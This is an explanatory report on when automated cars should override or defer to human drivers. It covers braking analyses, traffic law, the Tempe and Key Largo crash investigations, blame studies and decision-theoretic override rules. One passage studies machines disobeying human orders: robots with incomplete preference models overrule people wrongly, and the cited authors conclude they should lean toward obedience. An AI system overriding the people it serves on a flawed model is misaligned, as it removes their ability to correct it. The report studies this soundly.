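with a warning: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects the inaction) × P(driver responds to the warning)

with automatic braking: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects the inaction)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.6. A warning then avoids 56% of the crashes and automatic braking avoids 94%. Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

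The computer can also classify a safe situation as dangerous. This error is equally likely whether the computer responds with a warning or automatic braking, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan point this out but don't quantify the harm or how often safe and dangerous situations occur. Both matter because safe situations are far more common than dangerous ones.

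Suppose the computer assesses a million situations in which the driver is not braking. Ten are dangerous, and it mistakes one in 10,000 of the safe ones for a danger. Automatic braking would prevent about 9.4 crashes, compared with about 5.6 for a warning, but it would also activate needlessly 99 times. It is better overall than a warning only if fewer than about 3.8% of those needless activations cause a crash of similar severity.

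Another advantage of automatic braking is that it can wait longer than a warning, which must leave the driver time to respond. The computer makes fewer mistakes when it waits for more information, so automatic braking may cause fewer false alarms than a warning that comes early enough to be useful.

The analysis may also be too favourable to the machine because it treats the probability of detecting a hazard as independent of why the driver failed to act. In Wang and colleagues' simulator study, drivers often missed hazards in the dark, where pedestrian AEB also performs worst. The machine may therefore fail more often in the situations where the driver needs it.

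In the second case, the system would stop a driver from changing lanes because the driver hasn't noticed a faster car coming from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with two kinds of automatic protection. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection temporarily ignores the driver's steering. It prevents the most crashes when the system is right, but when the system is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change, which could be dangerous if the driver was steering away from something ahead.

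In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, people readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept hard protection, which blocked them from changing lanes, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

They conclude that machines sometimes need to take authority without waiting for the driver's approval, and that drivers should be able to take it back when necessary. The first claim is well supported for emergencies in which the driver does nothing. The second depends on whether the driver has time to respond and is acting deliberately.

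### Should the human always have the last word?

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h while the driver is looking at a phone. To avoid a crash, the car must start braking at least 0.9 seconds before it would hit the vehicle. If the system asks for permission at that point and the driver takes 0.8 seconds to answer, the car will have only 0.1 seconds left to brake and will hit the vehicle at about 47 km/h. A system that had to wait for the driver's consent would therefore be unable to prevent this crash.

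Asking drivers earlier would leave them time to answer, but the system would then ask about many situations they were going to handle anyway, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the question.

Letting the driver cancel automatic braking is easier to defend, because the car can brake while the driver works out what is happening. But the driver should not always be able to cancel it. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake in front of a shop window gives a strong, clear command, and obeying it would cause a crash.

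The case for letting the driver cancel automatic braking is strongest at high speeds, where the system has to brake before it can detect whether the driver was going to steer. An alert driver may also know that the system is braking for a shadow. Cancelling after one second is too late to prevent the first jolt, but it can still keep the car from stopping in the path of a truck.

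## Who has the final say in law, and who is blamed after a crash?

Traffic law usually gives the human the final say, but lawmakers have added exceptions as driving has become more automated. In most of Europe, the starting point is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, whose Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Read literally, that would rule out a car that overrides its driver.

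An amendment relaxed this in 2016. Under Article 8(5bis), a system that influences the driving is acceptable if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles or, failing that, if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that meets the technical rules therefore doesn't have to let the driver override it in every case. This leaves room for the clause in Regulation No. 157 under which a Level 3 car may suppress an input that is about to cause a collision. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver counts as met while a car is using an ADS that complies with a country's technical rules and its law on the system's operation, but only within that country.

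### National rules

Germany's Road Traffic Act has one set of rules for automated cars with a driver and another for cars without one. Since 2017, the driver of a "highly or fully automated" car must be able to override the system or switch it off by hand at any time. The driver may stop watching the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system requests it, or if the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A burst tyre would probably count as an obvious circumstance. A driver can therefore be at fault for failing to override the system even if it gave no warning.

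The rules for driverless cars date from 2021 and apply in approved areas. A person in the role of "technical supervision" can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must stop safely. Such a rule should prevent errors like Waymo's school bus error.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone who is in a position to control a car that is driving itself but isn't controlling it. Section 47 gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The immunity ends if the car issues a "transition demand" and the user fails to take over in the time allowed. It also doesn't cover the user's own driving after they take the controls.

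A British user who sees the car making a mistake and does nothing is therefore safe from prosecution for the resulting crash, but one who grabs the wheel and hits a cyclist may not be. This rule is fair to people who are allowed to stop watching the road, but it also gives them a reason not to override the car, whereas German law puts pressure on the driver to act when the problem is obvious. The British government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so the immunity is still untested.

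Germany and Britain both separate paying the victim from deciding who was at fault. In Germany, the keeper of the car is generally liable regardless of fault. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a draft UN regulation for automated driving systems in general, not just Level 3, and sent it to the parent body for a vote in June. New UN regulations enter into force at least six months after notification, so this one could not bind anyone before 2027.

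The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention and has no federal standard for how an ADS must drive or when a human must be able to overrule it. NHTSA can order recalls of defective vehicles, and the states decide who counts as the driver. In Texas, for example, the owner of the ADS is the operator for the purposes of traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. Courts and juries settle much of the rest.

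### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, which was then developing its own ADS, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel. It was travelling at about 44 mph, and neither the system nor the driver braked in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera in the cabin:

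| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| **5.6 s** | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| **5.2 to 2.7 s** | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| **2.6 s** | It classes her as a bicycle |
| **1.5 s** | It classes her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her |
| **1.2 s** | It recognises an imminent collision, but holds back its response for one second |
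| **About 1 s** | The safety driver looks up at the road |
| **0.2 s** | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| **0.02 s** | The driver takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had enough time to stop the car. A car at 44 mph that can brake at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, so it had to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact, more than four seconds after the radar first detected Herzberg. But the software did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements and had to predict her path afresh.

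Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and the safety driver could take over, but the system did not alert the driver until the second had passed. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the system was designed to slow the car only gently. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would not have prevented this crash, but it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 16 mph.

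The safety driver had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity, which makes this a missed override. Uber had made such a lapse more likely by reducing its crews from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely checking whether drivers were watching the road. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on, the car avoided hitting Herzberg in 17.

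The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. No one else has been convicted, although the company decided to use the one-second delay, staff the car with one person and operate it without an emergency brake.

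### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S from his office to his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the pretrial evidence.

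On a mostly unlit two-lane country road, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, while Autopilot continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

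McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and braked at 7 m/s² could have stopped in about 320 feet. McGee also said he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, but he believed Autopilot would not hit a parked car.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. A message had appeared 66 seconds before the crash, warning that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no recorded reason. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed 55 metres to stop, so even immediate braking would not have stopped it in time.

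Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot stays engaged unless the driver presses the pedal more than 20% of the way, which McGee had not done. The owner's manual gives the collision warning a range of up to 525 feet. A warning at that distance would have prevented the crash if McGee had braked within 3.8 seconds, but a 2019 system may have detected the side of a dark car at night only from much closer. The plaintiffs' own expert on the car never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated.

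The case against Tesla was stronger on what the company knew about McGee. In three months, his car had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he had ignored its warnings to pay attention. There had been one earlier on this trip, and he could restore Autopilot each time by putting the car in park and then back into drive. Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on this road. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety", though there is no evidence that McGee heard this.

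### The trial and the appeal

Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads and because it did too little to keep them attentive. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) lists a third theory, that the car should have braked for a vehicle outside its lane.

Tesla answered that theory in part by testing what other cars would have done. Its expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, all 2019 models, toward target vehicles. In the first tests, the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph in daylight. Bloom excluded these because they were too different from the crash. She admitted the tests in which the cars approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 mph at night. Tesla says that no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

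Even if that is correct, it addresses only the braking theory. A car that refused to engage Autopilot on country roads, or that locked McGee out for the rest of the trip after a strikeout, would not have needed to detect the Tahoe. The plaintiffs' difficulty here was that McGee might have driven just as badly without Autopilot. Missy Cummings, who testified for them, thought the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, but conceded that he might have been distracted anyway.

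In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It assigned the other 67% to McGee, according to Fintool, though he had already settled with Benavides's family. Tesla owes about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives a figure of $329 million, which includes McGee's share of the compensatory damages.

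The parties also disputed the crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had argued in August that the court had already rejected the claim of bad faith. As with the Mountain View crash, outsiders need such data to check what the system would have done.

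Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general supports the company and argues that state law caps the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or roughly $128 million. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). As of 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so Tesla's 33% share of the blame may not survive the appeal.

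### Whom do people blame?

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, published in 2020, tested how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control. Participants read about a car with a primary driver, who does the driving, and a secondary driver, who monitors and can intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. Every story ended with the death of a pedestrian, in one of two ways:

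- **Bad intervention.** The primary driver is on a safe course. The secondary driver takes over and swerves into the pedestrian.
- **Missed intervention.** The primary driver is heading for the pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve away.

Participants then rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame, and in the first three studies also for having caused the death.

After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first study, the driver who wrongly intervened scored about 64 points more than the other one, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. After a missed intervention, when both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more:

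| Study | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human when both err |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Cars with two drivers** | 786 | 16.9 points |
| **2. Repeat, compared with cars with one driver** | 382 | 17.5 points |
| **3. Choice between hitting one person and hitting five** | 389 | 3.6 points |
| **4. Stories in the style of a news report** | 375 | 10.7 points |
| **5. The same, with a representative American sample** | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

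Most of the difference seems to come from leniency toward the machine. In the first study, a machine driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it but 57 when a human did, although it had done the same thing in both cases. Participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, so a belief that machines can't do better does not explain the leniency.

The effect is much weaker in the fifth study, which has the largest and most representative sample. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. The third study's result is also fragile. The preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reported no significant difference between human and machine. The published version left out the ratings of the car's programmer and found a significant difference. The direction of the effect is consistent, but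 it may be very small in the general public.

### What this means for juries

Awad and colleagues expect juries to let manufacturers off too lightly when both the human and the machine make mistakes, so they recommend federal safety rules instead of leaving the standards to lawsuits. The Tempe case fits this pattern, although prosecutors, not a jury, made the decisions. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School. That verdict is harder to interpret because the jurors may have found nothing wrong with the car.

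Key Largo fits less well. The jury gave the human the larger share of the blame, but the bias in the experiments is far too small to explain a split of 67 to 33. Blame ratings, unlike a jury's percentages, don't have to add up to 100, but converting the average ratings for a car like Tesla's into shares gives the human about 54% in the second study and 51% in the fifth. The jurors also had good reason to put McGee well above that, because he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, while the human in the experiments only fails to swerve.

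The $200 million in punitive damages is also the opposite of the leniency that Awad and colleagues predicted. Their participants read a short story about a crash, whereas the jurors heard about Tesla's marketing and what the company knew about careless drivers. The verdict suggests that evidence about a company's conduct can outweigh a small bias in its favour, though a single verdict can't refute the prediction, particularly while it is under appeal. Federal rules may still be better, because juries see only crashes that have already happened and most of these cases never reach a jury.

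More importantly for overrides, the experiments also imply that someone who mainly wants to avoid blame should intervene less often than safety requires. In the second study, a human monitor scored about 82 for a bad intervention and 68 for a missed one, although either mistake killed one pedestrian. A machine monitor scored about 79 and 49, so the incentive not to intervene is stronger for a carmaker designing emergency braking than for a driver. Awad and colleagues also worry that people may learn not to correct a machine's mistakes so that the machine is blamed.

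### Fault is not the same as causation

A jury's percentages express how responsible it holds each party, and they determine who pays. The verdict doesn't mean that Tesla caused a third of the crash, because when two parties could each have prevented a crash, each failure can be a full cause of it. In Tempe, for example, Herzberg would probably have lived if the safety driver had braked three seconds before the impact, or if the system had braked a second and a half before it.

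Civil courts also treat probabilities differently from engineers. Suppose 100 drivers like McGee are heading for the same crash, and a stricter lockout would prevent it in 60 of the cases. An engineer would credit the lockout with preventing 60% of the crashes. A court that asks whether the lockout would "more likely than not" have prevented the crash would answer yes in all 100 cases, or no in all 100 if the lockout worked in only 40.

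Whose decision was better is a narrower question still, and in these two crashes it has little to do with who was blamed. In Tempe, there was no conflict between the human and the system until the last fifth of a second, because neither was doing anything to avoid the pedestrian. In Key Largo, the conflict was over speed. The system had set 45 mph and McGee overrode it to go 62, which nearly doubled the car's kinetic energy. The system's speed was clearly better, even if the car would still have run the stop sign at 45. A juror could agree and still find Tesla partly responsible for letting McGee use Autopilot on that road after 23 strikeouts.

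## What rule would let the better judgement prevail in each situation?

When the human and the system disagree, the car has to settle the disagreement before anyone knows the outcome. Decision theory's general rule is to choose the action with the lower expected loss, which is how bad each possible mistake would be, weighted by its probability. The rule favours neither the human nor the system in advance, and it uses what each would do as evidence about the road.

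### Weighing a missed hazard against needless braking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver and an ADS both monitor the road, and that a hazard is present in 10% of cases. Missing it costs 100, and braking for nothing costs 5. If p is the probability of a hazard, then:

expected loss from carrying on = 100 × p

expected loss from braking = 5 × (1 − p)

Braking is better if the odds of a hazard, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05. This is a probability of about 4.8%, so the car should often brake even though there is probably nothing there.

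The human detects 90% of hazards and brakes needlessly in 30% of the cases without one. The system detects 80% and brakes needlessly in 5%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is also mistaken. In 10,000 cases:

| Who would brake? | Cases with a hazard | Cases without | Odds of a hazard | Loss if the car brakes | Loss if it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
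| **Both** | 720 | 135 | 5.33 | 675 | 72,000 |
| **Only the human** | 180 | 2,565 | 0.070 | 12,825 | 18,000 |
| **Only the system** | 80 | 315 | 0.254 | 1,575 | 8,000 |
| **Neither** | 20 | 5,985 | 0.003 | 29,925 | 2,000 |

The odds exceed 0.05 in the first three rows, so the car should brake whenever either party would. Neither party has general authority under this rule, because whoever wants to brake prevails. The average loss is (675 + 12,825 + 1,575 + 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1.71. Leaving every decision to one party costs more:

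human alone: 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 2.35

system alone: 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.23

When only the human would brake, 93% of the stops are needless, but the 180 hazards are worth the trouble.

Suppose the human brakes needlessly in 50% of the cases without a hazard. The second row, where only the human would brake, then has 4,275 cases without a hazard instead of 2,565. The odds of a hazard fall to 0.042, so the car should carry on. When only the system would brake, the odds rise to 0.36, so the car should brake. The system should therefore prevail in every disagreement once the human's false-alarm rate passes about 42%, even though the human still detects more hazards.

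The answer also depends on how bad each error is. Survey ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues imply that avoiding an imaginary hazard is about 26% as bad as failing to avoid a real one, not 5%. At that threshold, the car in the first example should brake only if both the human and the system would, because when only the system detects a hazard, the odds that it is real are 0.254, just below the threshold. Survey ratings are a poor basis for setting a real threshold, but these show how much the choice of threshold can affect when the car should brake.

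A system can also use this kind of rule to warn the driver instead of taking control. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype whose voice alerts became more urgent the further a driver's decisions fell below the best achievable value. Drivers' decisions improved but took more mental effort, and only eight people took part.

### Shared mistakes

Braking whenever the human or the system would brake works well because each catches hazards that the other misses. If their errors are independent, the system misses only 20% of the hazards that the human misses. If their errors are not independent, it could miss all of them, perhaps because both fail to notice pedestrians in dark clothing, even if each party's own detection rate and false alarms stayed the same.

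The system now never detects a hazard that the human has missed, so its alarm is always false when it alone would brake. When only the human would brake, there is a real hazard 100 times and none 2,565 times, which gives odds of 0.039 that the hazard is real. The car should brake only if both would. The average loss under that rule is 2.07. If the car brakes when either would, the average loss is 2.51, which is worse than leaving every decision to the human or every decision to the system.

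In this example, an alarm that only the human raises is no longer worth following once the system misses about 72% of the hazards that the human misses. An analyst can't tell whether this is the case from each party's separate error rates, and needs records of both judgements in the same events.

False alarms do less damage when the human and the system share them, because there are fewer needless stops in total. If every shadow that fools the system also fools the human, braking whenever either would brake gives a loss of 1.55.

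Darkness alone can cause drivers and pedestrian emergency braking to make mistakes in the same situations, since both do worse in it. Even if their errors are independent within the night and within the day, pooling the two periods makes the errors look correlated, because most of each party's errors happen at night.

### Separate rates for night and dense traffic

A rule based on average error rates can be wrong in every condition. Suppose half of the cases occur by day and half at night, with hazards in 10% of each. The system's error rates are the same in both. The human detects 98% of hazards by day, with a 20% false-alarm rate, and 82% at night, with a 40% false-alarm rate. These average to the original 90% and 30%.

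| Odds of a hazard | Only the human would brake | Only the system would brake | Who should prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 0.115 | 0.044 | The human |
| **Night** | 0.048 | 0.533 | The system |
| **Average rates** | 0.070 | 0.254 | Whoever would brake |

The human should win every disagreement by day, and the system should win every one at night. A rule based on the average rates is right for neither period, although the loss from using it is small here (1.71 instead of 1.66). The average rates would also change with the mix of day and night in the data, which is the same confounding problem that affects crash rates.

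Needless braking is more dangerous in dense traffic because another car is close behind. If the harm assigned to it doubles to 10, the threshold for braking rises to 0.1 and the car should ignore an alarm raised only by the human. But hazards are also more common there. If they are present in 20% of cases, the odds of a hazard given that alarm rise to 0.158, which is above the threshold, so the car should brake.

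The best rule depends heavily on how often hazards occur. If there is a hazard in only one case in 1,000, the odds of a hazard are 0.048 even when both the human and the system would brake, so with these error rates the car should never brake. A real emergency braking system therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 5%. The same applies to a driver who is tempted to take over at every surprise on a quiet motorway.

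### The driver's intention as evidence

A human's judgement can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary casino. Its slot machines stand in pairs, and each gambler is inclined toward one of the two. The inclination depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking, though the gambler doesn't realise this. The casino has worked out the pattern and sets the payouts accordingly:

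| Chance of winning | Machine the gambler is about to play | The other machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Sober** | 10% | 50% |
| **Drunk** | 20% | 40% |

Half of the gamblers are drunk, so people who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. When government inspectors assign players to machines at random, each machine pays 30%, the legal minimum, so an algorithm that simply tries both machines learns nothing useful. But a gambler who notices which machine they are about to play, and then plays the other, wins 45% of the time.

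The usual way to choose between actions is to compare their average results. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the results among occasions on which the person was about to make a particular choice:

choose the action a with the highest E[outcome of a | the human intends b]

Here, E stands for the average. The best rule that can use the human's intention can never do worse than the best rule that ignores it, because the rules that can use the intention include those that ignore it. It does better only if something the system cannot observe affects both the human's choice and the outcome.

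The braking example follows the same principle. The human's wish to brake changed the estimated odds of a hazard because the human had noticed things the system missed, and combining their judgements worked better than relying on either one alone.

### A computer in the steering wheel

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) applies the idea to a car. A driver called Doc turns the wheel left or right. Rob, a computer in the wheel, senses Doc's choice and makes the final decision about where the car goes. Road conditions affect both Doc's choice and whether the car crashes.

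Suppose, with invented numbers, that Doc has to steer around an obstacle. There is ice on one side, equally often the left and the right, and Rob's sensors can't detect it. The car crashes 40% of the time if it drives over the ice and 10% of the time if it avoids it. Doc mistakes the shine for clear road and steers toward the ice in 70% of cases.

- If Doc decides, the crash risk is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%.
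- If Rob decides without considering Doc's choice, it is 25%.
- If Rob always does the opposite of what Doc intends, it is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%.

If Doc instead steered away from the ice 70% of the time, Rob could reach 19% by obeying him. Doc would be useless as a source of information only if he were right exactly half the time.

Rob can learn this without knowing about ice. Rob sometimes changes Doc's choice and sometimes leaves it alone, recording what Doc intended, where the car went and whether it crashed. The crash rate on trips where Doc intended to go left and Rob went right estimates the risk of going right when Doc wants to go left. Rob has to try both directions often enough for each intention, without letting hidden conditions influence which one it tries. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) introduced a form of this procedure.

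Skalnes assumes that the road conditions do not change while Rob is intervening and that Rob senses Doc's choice accurately. The first assumption is reasonable if Rob needs only a few hundredths of a second. But at 50 km/h a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, which can be enough to make one of the options impossible.

The second assumption is harder to meet. People change their minds, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice, which their procedure intercepts just before the person acts. That is possible when a gambler reaches for a lever, but a driver corrects the steering continuously. A computer that waits for the driver's final decision may act too late, and one that responds to the first small movement may misinterpret it.

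There is also an unsolved problem when Rob intervenes more than once. Suppose Doc uses the indicator and then turns the wheel, and Rob can change both. Once Rob has changed the indicator, Doc's steering is partly a response to that change. Rob can still measure how well its own pair of interventions works, but Skalnes leaves open how to estimate what would have happened if Rob had reversed both choices that Doc would naturally have made. This matters a good deal for anything longer than a single swerve, because a drive consists of thousands of linked choices.

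### When should a car obey?

In the cases so far, the human and the car have had the same goal but different assessments of the facts. Sometimes the car lacks information about what the human wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives two driving examples. A car should certainly let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

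In their model, the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the robot has to infer this from the human's orders. For a car, the features might include arrival time and comfort. In each round, the human orders an action, usually a good one but not always the best. The robot then works out which preferences would explain the orders so far and does whatever suits those preferences. Milli and colleagues measure two things:

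obedience = probability that the robot follows the order

autonomy advantage = average value of the robot's action − average value of the ordered action

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the human always gives the best order. If the human is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn because the orders are less informative.

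The proofs assume that the robot's model of human preferences includes everything that matters. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that chose among ten actions in each round. Robots with incomplete models disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the models instead included irrelevant extra features, the robots erred toward obedience but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

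Leaving a relevant feature, such as snow, out of a car's model is dangerous. Suppose the owner orders a normal speed on 16 dry days and a low speed on 4 snowy ones. A car that cannot represent snow cannot distinguish these days, so it will treat the 4 slow orders as random mistakes and overrule the owner whenever it snows.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, calculates what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If it uses one common method, which infers the preferences that make the orders most probable, it should nearly always agree with a single order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for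 themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The model suits choices such as cruising speed or following distance, where the owner's wishes matter and there is time to infer them. It suits emergencies less well because it assumes the robot always sees the state of the world correctly. Hardly anyone wants to hit a pedestrian, so disagreement in an emergency is usually about what is on the road.

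The warning about missing features does apply to driving. An ADS that cannot represent a police officer's authority will treat the officer's signal to drive through a red light as an error. But obeying a human isn't always safe, as Waymo's school bus case shows.

### Learning when to consult the human

A system can learn from experience when to follow a human and when to do something else. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps a separate record of results for each action the human might intend. It favours actions that have worked well when the human had that intention, but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried. They prove that its average shortfall from the best intention-based rule shrinks toward zero over time. In the casino, an algorithm that ignores intentions falls short by 15 percentage points on every play, however long it runs.

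This requires the human to be available all the time, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) consider a system that may consult the human only part of the time. They simulate a physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The system knows how treatment works in general, but only the physician can see the patient's mood and wealth, which also affect the outcome.

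The simulated physician is terrible. The patient is healthy after 10% to 30% of visits if the system follows the physician's choice, and after 70% to 90% if it does the opposite. A hybrid system switches between deciding alone and using the physician's choice as evidence. It has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer, so the switch can depend only on the patient's current measurements. Zhang and Bareinboim calculated the best policy under different limits on how often it may ask:

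| Who decides | Share of time using the physician's input | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician alone** | – | 4,649 |
| **System alone** | None | 12,162 |
| **Hybrid** | Up to 10% | 13,023 |
| **Hybrid** | Up to 50% | 15,580 |
| **Hybrid** | Up to 90% | 18,736 |
| **System with constant input** | All | 19,650 |

The system alone does no better than choosing treatments at random, which scores 12,147. Allowing input half the time brings 46% of the possible gain, so choosing when to ask adds little in this example. A car might do better, because it could request input only when its sensors are known to be weak, such as in glare or heavy rain.

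These results show that the mathematics works, but they don't show that human input is this useful in practice, because Zhang and Bareinboim chose the probabilities and no real physician is so reliably wrong. The hybrid system also had a complete model of the patient from the start, so it could calculate when to switch instead of learning when to do so. In a separate simulation, a system that used the physician's input had to learn from experience. It took 25 rounds to settle on a good policy, or 2 if it first received 5,000 observations of the physician at work.

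The simpler calculations assume that hidden conditions do not carry over from one step to the next, but ice and driver fatigue can last for miles. A system would then have to keep updating its estimates of them. Zhang and Bareinboim show how to do this, though the best policy is much harder to compute.

In their model, consulting the human also causes no delay. But drivers take seconds to respond to a takeover request, so a car can't get their full attention for just half a second. It would have to involve the driver for longer stretches, for example by asking them to supervise through a whole set of roadworks.

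### Four difficulties on the road

**Time.** A car can apply the expected-loss rule almost instantly if engineers have calculated the thresholds in advance, but the driver may not reach a judgement in time. In the table, a driver who didn't brake had usually decided that there was no hazard, but in an emergency the driver may not have reacted yet.

Suppose that by the last moment to brake, drivers have responded to only 30% of hazards and have braked needlessly in 10% of the other cases. A driver's inaction is now weak evidence of safety, so when the system would brake and the driver does not, the odds of a hazard are 1.4 instead of 0.25. This supports Inagaki and Sheridan's case for letting a machine act when the driver does nothing. Time pressure also makes drivers more likely to react to hazards that don't exist, and if their false-alarm rate is high enough, the system should prevail in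 every disagreement.

The intention-based methods have the same problem, since there may be no intention to detect. Obeying the human by default makes most sense when there are several seconds to spare.

A software update can change which rule is best. In the original example, the system detects 80% of hazards, and an alarm that only the human raises is worth following until that rate passes about 86%. If an update raised the rate to 95%, relying on the system alone would give an average loss of 0.73, while the old rule of braking when either party would brake would give 1.56, more than twice as much.

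After the software changes, engineers can rerun recorded drives to measure its new error rates, but not the driver's. The change is a bigger problem for a system that learned by trial and error if one of its actions was "continue with the software's plan", because its past results came from the old software.

**Rare crashes.** Learning by trial is quick in the casino but slow for rare crashes. Distinguishing a 15% chance of winning from a 45% chance takes about 17 plays of each kind, if the difference must be twice its standard error. By the same standard, distinguishing a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 120,000 conflicts for each action. The car would have to take the worse action in half of these conflicts, and some of the trials would injure people.

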